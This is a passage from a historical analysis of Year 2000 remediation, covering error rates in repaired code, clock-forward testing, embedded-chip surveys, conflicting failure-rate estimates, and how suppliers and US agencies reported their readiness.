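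AverStar, which checked repaired code for many customers, including the agency that ran Medicare, said it typically found 20 to 40 errors in every 100,000 lines, according to Route Fifty's *HCFA begins code checkups* (1999). The company had a business interest in reporting a high number.

Some errors were new ones that programmers had introduced while making repairs. Three estimates appeared in the trade press in 1999:

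- Steve Angelo, vice president of Reasoning, a company that sold code inspections, said in ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999) that even the best programmer makes three errors in every 100 changes. ESJ's *Fault Free Software* (1999) traces a 3 percent rate to a study of software reengineering projects, so it may not come from Y2K work.
- Dan Galorath's company used estimating software to predict how many new defects one client would have after repairing and testing 682 systems. As ESJ's *Post-2000 Errors* (1999) reports, it predicted more than 8,000 in 44 million lines, and expected the client to find and repair only about 35 percent of them in the first year.
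- Jones calculated that there was at least one defect for every 144 lines of COBOL that had been through Y2K repair. He counted almost 800 in the average program, and classed most of them as "bad fixes" rather than missed dates.

These figures are easier to compare per 100,000 lines. For Angelo's, the calculation below follows the NIST bulletin in assuming that 1 or 2 percent of lines are modified, and it counts each modified line as one change.

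| Source of the estimate | Errors per 100,000 lines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AverStar | 20 to 40 | Its own inspections of repaired code |
| Angelo | 30 to 60 | A general error rate for changes to code |
| Galorath | About 18 | A model's prediction of what would remain after testing |
| Jones | About 690 | His calculation for programs under repair |

Jones was probably counting defects across all the lines in a large application, before the programmers had finished testing. At one defect per 144 lines, 800 defects works out to about 115,000 lines, which is far too many changed lines for an average program. If he did mean only changed lines, his rate falls to between 7 and 14 errors per 100,000 lines of the whole program.

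The other three estimates are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AverStar counted all the errors it found, of every kind, while Galorath predicted only new ones that testing would miss. Both companies, like Angelo's, had something to sell. The re-inspections at the Federal Supply Service and Pratt & Whitney are more convincing because the customers reported the errors. They support only the modest conclusion that a careful organisation that believed it had finished could still have errors in its code. None of these rates measures how many errors would have stopped a system working.

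### Moving the clock forward

The other main check was to set a computer's clock to a date after 1999 and see what went wrong. Unlike a search for names, this could expose a faulty date whatever the programmer had called it. Thomas describes a test of the systems for the Millennium Dome, the London exhibition hall due to hold a reception on the last night of 1999. Engineers set the clock to five minutes before midnight on 31 December and waited. The systems produced so many error messages that they scrolled off the screen before anybody could read them.

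Testers had to change the clock on an isolated copy of the system. IBM warned that changing it could cause passwords, user accounts and software licences to expire. If a system automatically deleted files after a year, setting its clock to 1 January 2000 would make it delete everything from before 1999. Moving the clock back could also cause trouble, because it would leave files dated in the future.

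Changing the clock did not expose every fault. In the licence example, line 6 never checks today's date. It compares the expiry year with 90, so it gives the same answer whether the clock is set to 1997 or 2000. To expose the fault, a tester needs a record for a licence that expires in 2000 or later. Testers could create such records by "aging" real data, as *A Year 2000 Tool Suite* describes, moving every date forward or back by the same amount. Adding three years to a licence that expires in 1998 changes its expiry year to 01, and line 6 rejects it.

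Van Deursen and colleagues list other dates that testers should try, including 29 February 2000 and, for a program that used windowing, the years on either side of its cut-off. They also recommend running a system's daily, weekly and monthly jobs. A test on 1 January might never start the program that closes the accounts at month's end.

The main weakness of clock-forward testing is that it can only find faults in code that runs during the test. Many organisations reused their regression tests, the standard checks that a change has not broken anything else. A software vendor named Carrai told Route Fifty in 1998 that these tests typically ran less than 20 percent of an application's date logic. He admitted he was biased, since he was arguing for tools that measured how much code a test had run. Sze and Lyu, of the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation and the Chinese University of Hong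 Kong, built such a tool for COBOL, which recorded the paths data took through a program during a test. They built it because IBM's mainframes lacked such tools. Many mainframe teams therefore probably had no good way to check Carrai's figure on their own systems.

Testers might also miss the same cases that the people searching the code had missed. *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections* makes this point by quoting the software engineer Harlan Mills, who called planned testing "a source of anecdotes, not data".

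A program could also run to the end and give a wrong answer that nobody noticed. A negative age is easy to spot, but IBM warned that a program not expecting negative numbers may ignore the minus sign. In 2000, it would record a person born in 1961 as 61 years old instead of 38 or 39. There would be no error message, and 61 is a believable age. To catch this, testers had to know the right answer in advance. For dates before 2000, they could usually get it from the unrepaired program, but for later dates somebody had to work it out.

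The US Defense Logistics Agency used most of these methods on its main supply system, a 1960s system that managed items such as clothing and medical supplies. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Year 2000 Computing Issues* (1999), the agency began the work in July 1996. Its programmers wrote their own tools to find dates and insert repairs. They then tested critical dates and simulated exchanges with other systems, and a contractor reviewed the results. By October 1998 the agency had finished testing 2,942 programs with about 4.7 million lines of code. At AverStar's rate, re-inspecting that much repaired code would have found between 940 and 1,880 errors.

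The agency did not begin moving the clock forward until 17 March 1999. It certified the system as Y2K compliant 13 days later, based on its earlier tests. The auditors called the testing intensive but could not see complete results, because the agency's procedure allowed staff to discard them once a program was back in use. Staff had checked many results on screen and thought printing them all would use too much paper. Some of the supply centres that used the system had kept samples, but others had kept nothing.

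## Finding date-dependent chips in equipment and buildings

Programmers who repaired business systems could usually read the code they were searching, but people who checked lifts, pumps and production lines usually could not. The computer inside such equipment, called an embedded system, typically keeps its program in a memory chip as machine instructions, without the names that a search for YEAR or DATE relied on. Companies rarely had the source code for these systems and often could not be sure who had made the chips, according to IndustryWeek's *Far from the madding code*.

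### Why equipment was harder to search

The company that made a machine might not know which processors it contained, because it bought them from several vendors depending on the price. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others felt no responsibility for machines that had been resold several times. John Gunn, who checked the chips at a waste treatment plant for North Shore City Council in New Zealand, told the NZ Herald that finding one suspect chip did not make similar ones easy to identify, since they came from so many manufacturers.

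Even devices that looked the same could differ. ABB Review (1998), published by an engineering company that supplied control systems to power stations and factories, mentions two seemingly identical electronic balances, only one of which had a Y2K problem. This could happen because a date passed through several layers of hardware and software, and manufacturers changed each layer over the years. Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, describes what could go wrong at each one:

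- The clock chip might store only two digits of the year. Some chips appeared to store four but had the 19 fixed in the hardware.
- The driver, the program that reads the clock, might drop the first two digits to save memory.
- A library of date routines might ignore the century and always supply 19.
- The application, the program that does the device's actual job, might keep two-digit years in its own records.

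A fault in any one layer was enough to produce a wrong date. *A Primer on Embedded Systems* (Berger, 1998), a guide for electricity companies, explains how this could mislead an inspector. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a clock chip that stores two-digit years with one that stores all four digits. The application still expects two digits, so the new driver discards the first two. An inspector who opens the case and looks up the chip would conclude that the device is safe.

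An inspector could also miss the clock. Manufacturers had begun to put whole systems on a single custom-made chip, and nobody could see from the outside whether it included a clock. Berger's example is a remote terminal unit, which collects readings from sensors and sends them to another computer. Engineers knew the unit handled dates, but they could not see a clock chip on its circuit board. They replaced its processor with an in-circuit emulator, a tool that does the processor's work while recording each step, and watched the unit process dates. Berger thought this was worth the effort because the electricity company had many identical units. He was not a neutral judge, because his employer, Applied Microsystems, had carried out the analysis and was developing a date-finding product.

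Responsibility for the search was often unclear. Marsha Williams, an information technology manager at the medical equipment maker Cobe Cardiovascular, said in IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare* that nobody seemed to claim ownership of factory equipment. Computer departments did not traditionally oversee it. The manufacturing units that used it were willing to take responsibility, but did not necessarily understand the problem.

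Buildings had the same difficulty. Thomas notes that in June 1998 the construction company Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings it had completed since 1984 that their ventilation, heating and intruder alarms might fail. An inventory that covered only computers would have missed these systems. The Air Force's list, by contrast, had grown to include traffic lights and railway crossing gates.

### Listing the devices on a site

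A survey usually began with drawings and manuals from the plant's operator and suppliers. These were often missing or out of date, because engineers had modified the plant over 15 or 20 years without updating them. ABB told operators to check the equipment in person as well, because in its experience the equipment always differed from the documents. The documents might also leave out a product's exact version, which could matter, as the two balances showed.

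Equipment inventories could be long. Nissan surveyed about 1,800 devices at its car plant in Smyrna, Tennessee. Auckland Healthcare, which ran hospitals in New Zealand, had 14,000 items of biomedical equipment. Its Y2K compliance manager, Michael De Coursey, told the NZ Herald that most tests were straightforward and that the biggest problem was the number of items, made worse because many kept moving around the hospital.

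Surveyors could easily overlook a processor in a machine that did not look like a computer. In Packaging World's *Packagers prepare for Y2K* (1999), a manager at the oil company Pennzoil says that outside consultants audited some of its plants after the first survey and found microprocessors that staff had missed. These were in bottle-cap checking equipment and in machines that packed and sealed cartons. None of these microprocessors had a Y2K fault. Factories also had ordinary personal computers hidden inside control cabinets or behind touchscreens.

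For each device, the surveyors had to find out whether it stored or received a date and whether its function depended on that date. Traffic light controllers in Auckland did not use dates, so the city council expected no trouble. A recorder on a packaging line might put the wrong year in its logs while the line kept running. Kopp calls this a "beancounting" failure, as opposed to a functional failure, in which the system crashes or misbehaves. Owners could sometimes deal with a beancounting failure by correcting the records afterwards. But Kopp warns that in a badly designed system, a crash in the logging program could bring down the rest.

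Whether a device used dates was not always obvious from what it displayed. A machine that printed no dates might still use them internally, for example to calculate when it needed servicing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) gives servicing as the reason lifts used dates.

Many factories ran their machinery with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that follow a stored program. Engineers usually wrote these programs in "ladder logic", a language based on electrical circuit diagrams. By 1999 some PLC manufacturers supplied software that searched the ladder logic for dates. Steve Mitchell of the consumer goods company Amway thought this practically guaranteed finding everything, since software does not get tired as a person would. But a PLC could also have a date fault in its built-in software, which a search of the ladder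 logic would not cover. Thomas adds that some devices connected to PLCs took the date from their own clocks.

Berger suggested monitoring the cables between devices that nobody could open or read. His company and the Electric Power Research Institute were developing a box called the Y2K Sniffer, which plant staff could insert in a data cable. It would record anything that looked like a date, such as 12-31-99, for an expert to examine later. This would show where devices exchanged dates, but Berger acknowledged that it could not detect a device that used dates internally without sending them.

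### Asking the manufacturer, then testing

Most owners then asked the manufacturer whether the device was compliant. Andy Nurse, who managed embedded systems work at the British government's Action 2000, had seen suppliers take up to four months to reply, according to Process Engineering's *Leap Year of Faith* (2000). ABB found suppliers' information poor and often unreliable, and recommended speaking directly to the suppliers' technical experts. Kodak set up a shared database so that only one of its sites had to contact the maker of each control system. Many owners tested their equipment whatever the manufacturer said, partly because suppliers attached so many disclaimers to their answers.

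Testers usually moved the device's clock forward, as they did with business systems, but this was harder with machinery. To test a critical part of a plant, the operator had to shut the plant down, back up the system's state, and disconnect or simulate its links to other equipment. ABB Review explains that a paper mill might stop for only a few days around Christmas, and a power station or oil platform only once every two years. An operator who missed a shutdown in 1998 might not get another before 2000.

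ABB's list of test dates included 9 September 1999, because a program might read 9/9/99 as an end-of-file marker. Packaging World adds that some programmers had reportedly used the same date as a code to stop a machine. ABB also listed 31 December 2000, the 366th day of a leap year. A control program at an aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point in New Zealand had already failed on such a day. According to an International Y2K Cooperation Center account quoted by Thomas, the program subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996 this gave 0, but the program could only accept a positive number, so it shut down the whole system. Without computers to regulate their temperature, five of the cells that held the molten metal overheated and had to be scrapped. IndustryWeek put the damage at more than a million New Zealand dollars. A smelter in Tasmania ran the same software,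 but its clocks were two hours behind, so staff there heard about the failure in time to override the program by hand.

Some owners could not move the clock at all, or wanted to know what the software was doing with the date. Berger describes a test for clock chips that keep the year and the century in separate memory locations:

1. Connect a logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, to the wires between the processor and the clock chip.
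2. Set it to capture what happens whenever the processor reads the year.
3. Run the device normally until this occurs.
4. Check whether the processor also read the century at about the same time.

Berger considered a device's failure on this test "reasonably conclusive evidence" of a Y2K problem. But software that used windowing did not need the stored century, so a device that ran it could fail the test and still handle 2000 correctly.

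Testing devices one at a time was not enough. As Process Engineering points out, a device might run well with the wrong date but pass that date to a second system, which would shut down. The juice company Ocean Spray therefore moved the dates forward on entire packaging lines, using a General Motors standard with more than 20 date tests.

Some people who reported testing had done less than this. In a survey by Packaging World, 75 percent of respondents said their companies had tested all the equipment they considered appropriate. But a significant number of them had replaced the word "tested" with "evaluated", which could have meant only reading a letter from the manufacturer.

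### Repairing, replacing or working around a fault

Even when a test exposed a fault, engineers could not always find its source. Process Engineering reports a survey by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, in which nobody could find the source of the problem in 53 percent of the systems that sites had identified as non-compliant.

The oil producer Syncrude planned to "repair, replace, or retire" systems that it could not test. The options often depended on the type of memory chip. Engineers could load a corrected program into newer "flash" memory without removing the chip. Older chips often held a permanent program and were soldered in place, so the owner might have to replace the whole circuit board.

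Owners could leave some faults alone. ABB advised operators to find out exactly how a product was non-compliant, because many non-compliant products still worked without trouble. Auckland Healthcare put luminous labels on its non-compliant equipment, describing the problem and what to do about it, which was usually just to reset the date.

Others avoided the new dates by setting a clock back. Auckland City Council did this with the computer system that coordinated its traffic lights, even though the system had passed its tests. The NZ Herald reports that the council set the date to November 1970, so that the system would enter 1971, "the same calendar year as 2000". The year that matches 2000 is actually 1972, which also began on a Saturday and had a 29 February. If the newspaper reported the dates correctly, the system would have treated Saturday 1 January 2000 as a Friday. The council planned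 to use the system only to log faults that night.

When an owner could not tell whether a device was at risk, replacing it was often the simplest choice. At the North Shore waste plant, Gunn replaced every chip with "any suggestion of date dependency". He thought the chips might have caused problems, "but you can never be sure". Replacing them meant nobody would learn how many had been faulty.

With good records and the right people, the whole procedure could be quick. ABB gives a breakdown for the control and safety system on Shell's Draugen oil platform in the North Sea, which handled 9,000 input and output signals:

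| Step | Weeks of one person's work |
|---|---|
| Updating the inventory | 2 |
| Checking each product | 2 |
| Searching the application code | 1 |
| Checking the communication links | 2 |
| Testing the subsystems and the whole system | 2 |
| Total | 9 |

ABB had supplied this system and chose it as an example of success. The team included engineers who had helped design it, as well as Shell's most experienced staff. A plant that had lost its manuals and whose supplier no longer existed would presumably have needed much longer.

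### What the tests found at Kraft and Chrysler

The food company Kraft had reason to test every PLC in its factories. It classed all of them as mission-critical because they controlled food safety and quality. If a controller failed, the company would have to stop the process and destroy any food that might not be properly cooked.

Thomas quotes results from the International Y2K Cooperation Center on Kraft, which tested 832 programmable logic controllers and found that 10 percent had some date-related function. The account continues: "Of these 83, 4% had date-related problems functioning in 2000." Taken literally, this means about 3 controllers, but the writer might have meant 4 percent of all 832, which would be about 33.

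| | If 4% refers to the 83 | If 4% refers to the 832 |
|---|---|---|
| PLCs tested | 832 | 832 |
| PLCs with a date function | 83 | 83 |
| PLCs with a fault | About 3 | About 33 |
| Faulty share of PLCs with a date function | 4% | 40% |
| Faulty share of all PLCs tested | 0.4% | 4% |

The literal reading is more likely, since 3 out of 83 is 3.6 percent, which rounds to 4. In that case, Kraft examined about 277 controllers for each faulty one. It could have avoided most of the testing if it had known in advance which 83 controllers used dates, but finding that out was a large part of the work.

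In the middle of 1997, Chrysler tested a whole factory at once by shutting down its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and setting the clocks to 31 December 1999. "We got a lot of surprises," said its chairman, Robert Eaton. The security system shut down and would not let anybody in or out. The machines that recorded working hours also stopped, so the company could not have paid its employees. A survey limited to production machinery would have missed both systems.

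A few other tests and early failures had serious results. When the Hawaiian Electric utility in Honolulu tested its system, "it just stopped working", a systems analyst told The Christian Science Monitor (*Early birds fix the bug*). Some customers could have lost power, and others could have received electricity at a higher frequency, which would have made their clocks run fast. At the consumer goods company Unilever, a production line shut down because the laser printer that marked sell-by dates on products could not handle the year 2000.

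These cases show that date faults could stop important equipment. They provide little evidence of how common such faults were, because companies and journalists had more reason to talk about a dramatic test than an uneventful one. Kraft's results are more useful for estimating how common the faults were because they include the controllers that passed.

### The engineers who expected few failures

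Some engineers doubted early on that embedded systems would cause much trouble. In December 1997, Turley argued in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled* that many such systems would not be affected by the new century. They might track the time or the day of the week, but most had no use for the year. His example was a lift controller, which might behave differently at weekends but not from one year to the next.

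Turley did expect small errors. A lift that worked out the day of the week from the calendar could mistake 1 January 2000, a Saturday, for 1 January 1900, a Monday, and follow its weekday programme on a weekend. (Turley gives the 1900 date as a Thursday, which is also a weekday.) He thought the larger problem would be the mundane task of scheduling repairs, since engineers could not rewrite the permanent programs in many simple chips.

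Manufacturers and users made similar points. David Imming, who led Y2K work at the control systems company Fisher-Rosemount, said that a vast number of its products "don't care at all what century it is". De Coursey, who had to keep hospital equipment running, also thought people had overestimated the danger. His team found nothing that threatened a patient's health, despite media reports that had raised fears about defibrillators. Most of the manufacturers that Packaging World contacted in the summer of 1999 had found only minor potential problems. Kopp, who had once written embedded software, expected Y2K to be "a non-issue" for most embedded systems and a cause for concern in only "a small handful".

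The weakest part of Turley's argument was his claim that lifts and traffic lights were unlikely to stop working because their designers had explicitly tried to prevent it. The smelter at Tiwai Point had stopped a year before he wrote, because its programmers had not planned for a zero. The International Y2K Cooperation Center accepted that many PLCs would be unaffected, but warned that the affected ones tended to fail catastrophically because they had little memory to spare for handling errors. A backup controller of similar design would not help, since it would fail in the same way at the same time.

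Many of the people who organised surveys agreed with the sceptics that faults were rare. ABB estimated that more than 90 percent of the components in a control system were unaffected, and that most problems in the rest would not be severe. Nurse called the problem "a minefield with maybe just one mine in it". The two groups disagreed mostly about whether owners could trust a general rule that devices of a certain kind were harmless. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed, so it needed to know more than that most lifts did not use the year.

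### What the failure rates counted

Estimates of how many embedded systems would fail ranged from 0.001 percent to 80 percent. The highest came from a British government report, cited by Thomas, which put the number of embedded systems in the world at around 7 billion in 1996. According to research from 1997, about 5 percent of embedded systems failed Y2K compliance tests. The report gave a typical overall failure rate of around 15 percent in manufacturing, and 50 to 80 percent for more sophisticated systems.

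The research company Gartner Group gave separate rates for different kinds of device. According to Tech Monitor, Gartner's research director Andy Kyte explained them at a symposium before 2000. The simplest devices were microcontrollers, which were used in products such as washing machines and door chimes and rarely came with a clock. More complex microprocessors were riskier, especially if they had a clock on the same circuit board. Kyte thought the riskiest were large systems that combined many chips, such as those controlling factories and telephone networks.

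*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives two estimates of the failure rate for "embedded chips" in general. The forecast in late 1998 and early 1999 was that 2 to 3 percent would fail. An analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered this to 0.001 percent.

| Source | What it counted | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| British report, cited by Thomas | All embedded systems | About 5% |
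| British report, cited by Thomas | Systems in manufacturing | About 15% |
| British report, cited by Thomas | More sophisticated systems | 50 to 80% |
| Gartner Group | Microcontrollers | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| Gartner Group | Microprocessors that reach a clock over a network | Under 0.25% |
| Gartner Group | Microprocessors with a clock on the same board | 7% temporarily, 2% persistently |
| Gartner Group | Large systems with many chips | At least 35% |
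| Senate committee, late 1998 and early 1999 | "Embedded chips" | 2 to 3% |
| Senate committee, late 1999 | "Embedded chips" | 0.001% |

According to the committee's figures, the expected failure rate fell by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000 in about a year. But the final rate is the same as Gartner's for microcontrollers, and the earlier forecast is close to Gartner's rate of persistent failure for microprocessors with a clock. Switching from one row of Gartner's estimates to another could produce almost the whole fall without any new tests. The NZ Herald was still quoting Gartner's 2, 7 and 35 percent in late 1999, about when the committee's analysts arrived at 0.001 percent.

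If 0.001 percent was the average failure rate for all chips, and 2 percent of microprocessors with a clock failed persistently, then microprocessors with a clock could have made up no more than 1 in 2,000 chips, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 0.001 percent. Kyte said only that microcontrollers made up more than 80 percent of silicon devices, so up to 20 percent could have been something else. Either processors with clocks were very rare, Gartner's rate for them was much too high, or the committee's rate described mainly simple chips.

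The forecast of 2 to 3 percent is also hard to interpret as an average. Even if every chip other than a microcontroller had a clock on its board, and 9 percent of these failed temporarily or persistently, the average would be only 1.8 percent, because microcontrollers made up 80 percent of the total. The forecast probably came from different research or described a narrower group of chips.

The total number of devices depended on the definition as well. The British report counted 7 billion embedded systems in 1996, while Gartner counted 50 billion devices in late 1999. A passage from *Scientific American*, quoted in a mailing-list post by Brown (1999), gives 32 to 40 billion chips at the start of 1999. The number of embedded systems is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in three years, so these figures probably cover different things. The choice of definition greatly affected the expected number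 of failures. A 5 percent failure rate among 7 billion systems would mean 350 million failures, while a 0.001 percent rate among 50 billion devices would mean 500,000.

Counting whole systems gives higher fault rates than counting chips, because one faulty part can be enough to make a system fail. Kopp calculates the chance that a single device is safe by multiplying the chances that each of its layers is safe. The same calculation works for a plant, where, according to ABB, a modern control system often connected several hundred complex products. The table below assumes 200 components, each with the same independent chance of a fault.

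| Chance of a fault in each component | Chance of at least one fault in the system |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 39% |
| 2% | 98% |

So Gartner's rates of under 0.25 percent for some processors and at least 35 percent for large systems could both be right. Real plants often used many copies of the same component, and either all of them would have the fault or none would. This would concentrate the faults in fewer systems and lower the rates in the second column.

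The estimates also used different definitions of failure. The 5 percent in the British report had failed a compliance test, which a device could fail by printing the wrong year in a log. De Coursey asked whether equipment could harm a patient. His hospitals had enough non-compliant equipment to need labels, but he considered none of it dangerous.

Testing gave people good reason to worry less during 1999. Hospital and packaging-line staff who checked their own equipment mostly reported faults that were easy to fix. But by the last quarter of the year, many owners had repaired or replaced their faulty devices. If the tests behind the 0.001 percent figure included repaired or replaced equipment, they would have found fewer faults even if the earlier forecast had been correct.

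The fall from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent is therefore poor evidence of how wrong the early forecasts were. Kraft's count is a better guide for one kind of device, because it covers 832 controllers of a known type in one company's factories. On the more likely reading, 0.4 percent of them were faulty, which is about one-fortieth of the British report's rate for manufacturing but 360 times the rate the Senate committee reported for chips.

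## How suppliers, firms and governments reported their readiness

An owner who could not open a device or read its program had to rely on what the supplier said about it. Suppliers' answers went into inventories, firms and agencies counted the entries, and governments added up the counts. Most national figures were therefore based on self-reports, meaning organisations' statements about their own readiness, without outside checking.

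### Letters between firms

Auditors prompted many of the letters. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get all critical systems and equipment certified for 2000. Before approving a company's accounts, an auditor had to judge whether the company could stay in business, which was difficult if its systems might stop in January 2000. Companies rushed to get assurances from their suppliers.

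The simplest question was whether a product was Y2K compliant, but a "yes" meant little if the supplier and the customer defined compliance differently. In January 1997 BSI, the British standards body, published four rules that a customer could quote instead:

1. No value of the current date interrupts the system's operation.
2. Functions that use dates behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
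3. Wherever the system stores or exchanges a date, either the date includes the century or an unambiguous rule supplies it.
4. The system treats 2000 as a leap year.

Contracts and audit standards increasingly cited these rules. The rules still left a gap, because two products with different windowing cut-offs could both satisfy the third one.

Suppliers often had more to lose than to gain from a clear answer. A customer could use a written "yes" in court if the product failed, and might go elsewhere after a "no". The retailer Sears, for example, classed only 18 percent of the 5,000 suppliers on its electronic ordering network as critical. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that a supplier who failed a large customer's Y2K check might lose the business permanently.

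Companies therefore began to handle questions about their products through their lawyers instead of their engineers, according to the National Research Council. The Y2K office of the 375th Air Wing, at Scott Air Force Base, found that some vendors "just wouldn't say yes or no to the compliance status of anything". Other manufacturers sent "stacks upon stacks" of test results. One member of the office recalled that these all ended with the same disclaimer, in which the manufacturer reported what its own tests had found but did not confirm that the product would keep working after the rollover.

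Fear of lawsuits also discouraged suppliers from giving technical advice. At a Senate hearing in October 1997, the president of a computing company said that businesses worried about "leaving a smoking gun in the file". If a business explained how to connect to its systems and left something out, the other company might blame it for any resulting failure.

Some suppliers had a commercial reason to withhold a certificate. Thomas says many used the demand for assurances to force unnecessary upgrades on customers, and some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. A customer who was refused a certificate could not tell whether the supplier had found a fault, feared a lawsuit or wanted to sell a new model.

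Many firms did not reply to surveys. GAO told Congress in April 1999 that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had surveyed 384 drug companies and 459 suppliers of medical and surgical goods. Only 52 percent of the drug companies answered, and 32 percent of those said they were compliant. Of the medical and surgical suppliers, 54 percent answered, and about two-thirds of those said they were compliant. So about 17 percent of all the drug companies surveyed and 36 percent of the medical and surgical suppliers had told the department they were compliant. The department did not know whether the others had faulty systems or were avoiding a claim of compliance for legal reasons.

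Collecting answers in one shared place worked better. The Food and Drug Administration, working with Veterans Affairs, set up a clearinghouse for biomedical equipment so that each manufacturer could answer once for all hospitals. By 5 April 1999, 4,251 manufacturers had sent data and 399 had not. The agency also regulated these manufacturers, which probably helped its response rate. About 54 percent of those that replied said their products did not use dates, and 16 percent reported date problems, such as a wrong date on a display.

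### Attempts to get better answers

In July 1998, at the request of the White House, Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill to protect companies that shared Y2K information. President Clinton signed it on 19 October as the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act limited a company's liability for Y2K statements it had made in good faith that turned out to be wrong. It covered only statements, so a company could still be sued if its systems failed and it could not fulfil a contract.

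When the Senate committee's staff surveyed large transport companies before a hearing in September 1998, about half the respondents asked for such a law. In February 1999, four months after the act, the committee still found that most companies disclosed little. The companies usually said they feared lawsuits and losing a competitive advantage. The act dealt with only part of the lawsuit problem and did nothing about the competitive one.

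Publicly traded companies also had duties to their investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, told senators in July 1997 that existing law was sufficient and that investors would punish companies more severely than a regulator could. Senator Christopher Dodd objected that it might be too late by the time the market reacted. In November Bennett proposed a law requiring specific Y2K disclosures, and the SEC asked for a chance to solve the problem without it.

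Companies' disclosures about their Y2K readiness were poor, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Triaxsys Research examined the disclosures of the 250 largest public companies in April 1998 and could learn nothing meaningful about the progress of nearly half of them. Another witness said that many disclosures looked as if lawyers had heavily edited them. The SEC agreed that companies were disclosing more but that the quality had not improved.

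One cause was that many companies misunderstood what they had to disclose. Companies had to tell investors about anything "material", meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision, but many assumed that this applied only to the cost of repairs. A retailer with sales of $1 billion a year that was spending $200,000 on its tills might therefore say nothing, even though it could sell very little if the tills failed. In June 1998 the SEC promised guidance telling companies to consider what would happen if they did not finish the work. That September, pension and mutual fund managers told senators that they were still unimpressed by companies' disclosures.

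Four US banking agencies sent examiners into the institutions they supervised rather than depending on letters. They rated about 95 percent of the institutions satisfactory and under 1 percent unsatisfactory. Each bank's results were confidential by law, but the regulators had to publish any formal enforcement action. State insurance regulators relied more on what companies told them, and GAO found that they had started checking these reports late and had done too little checking.

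Visa, the payment network, could judge its member banks by whether its cards worked, rather than by the banks' written assurances. About 10 percent of card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Visa first asked banks to stop issuing such cards, then announced monthly charges for banks that still had trouble processing them. Thomas puts the charge at up to £10,000 a month, but a news report he quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000, depending on volume. According to the same report, Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still had faulty terminals. This method suited Visa because anybody could test a terminal with a card that expired in 2000, but few customers could test a supplier's whole factory.

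### How agencies' reports became a federal percentage

From May 1997, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, required the 24 largest US federal departments and agencies to report every quarter on their mission-critical systems. Each agency reported how many of these systems it had, how many were compliant, how far the rest had got through the five phases, and what the work would cost. In 1998 OMB asked another 41 organisations for information.

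OMB also sorted the large agencies into three tiers by their progress and required more frequent reports from those that were behind. In November 1998 it put six agencies, including the Defense Department, in the lowest tier. It rated another seven as making progress but still of concern, and 11 as satisfactory.

In September 1997 Representative Stephen Horn began issuing public report cards from Congress with a grade for each agency. Defense received a C− on the first, and the government as a whole failed all of the first six. An official at the Air Force Communications Agency told the National Research Council that Horn "probably did more to spur this whole process on than anybody". Bad publicity gave agencies a reason both to finish their repairs and to call systems finished too early.

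GAO compiled the results of the agencies' reports up to March 1999, OMB's deadline for completing all mission-critical systems:

| Date | Mission-critical systems that agencies reported as compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |

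Repairs account for much of this rise, but the percentage could also move because agencies changed what they counted. It fell between May and August 1997, presumably because agencies had added unrepaired systems to their lists or withdrawn some claims of compliance.

GAO's August 1998 testimony gives the underlying numbers for two of these dates. Agencies reported 1,598 compliant systems out of 7,649 in May 1997 and 2,914 out of 7,336 a year later. The list had shrunk by 313 systems. If it had stayed at 7,649, the share in May 1998 would have been 38 percent instead of 40, so the shorter list explains less than two points of the 19-point rise.

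How agencies defined a system could have had a much larger effect. OMB's first total left out the Social Security Administration because the agency had reported on more than 20,000 program modules instead of its 200 or so systems. If 90 percent of those modules were compliant, adding them would have raised the compliant share of federal systems in May 1997 from 21 to 71 percent. Adding 200 systems with the same compliance rate would have raised it to only 23 percent.

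The Defense Department had the most influence on the total. In May 1998 it reported 2,803 mission-critical systems, or 38 percent of the federal list:

| Status in May 1998 | Defense systems |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 480 |
| Under repair | 1,898 |
| Due for replacement | 255 |
| Due for retirement | 170 |

Only 17 percent of Defense Department systems were compliant, compared with 54 percent in the rest of the government. Retiring the last group would have raised the department's share to 18 percent without any repairs. This was legitimate progress as long as the department actually switched the systems off. The share could also change when units reclassified systems as mission-critical or not, as Air Force units did.

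The share rose fastest just before the deadline, by 18 points in the three months to February 1999 and by another 13 points in the March figures. The Senate committee had already noticed that many agencies' schedules showed steep improvement shortly before OMB's milestones. The jump doesn't prove false reporting, since a deadline can make people finish real work. But some agencies reported systems as compliant before anyone had independently checked them, and the Environmental Protection Agency had 57 such systems still under review.

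The count also gave every system the same weight, so it understated the importance of the remaining 8 percent. One of the unfinished systems was the Department of Health and Human Services' payment system, which sent states billions of dollars for programmes such as Medicaid. At the Federal Aviation Administration, 10 of the 52 unfinished systems were among those that posed the greatest risk to air traffic if repaired late.

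### Sixty percent of products, but no complete domain

Even accurate counts could mislead if they measured the wrong thing. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Megacenters Year 2000 Program* (1998) describes such a case at the Defense Megacenters, 16 computer centres that ran mainframes for the armed services and defence agencies.

Each customer's system ran in its own mainframe partition, called a domain. The domain held the customer's application and data, along with "executive software", which included the operating system and utilities such as database managers. The centres maintained the executive software, and programmers in the services and agencies maintained the applications.

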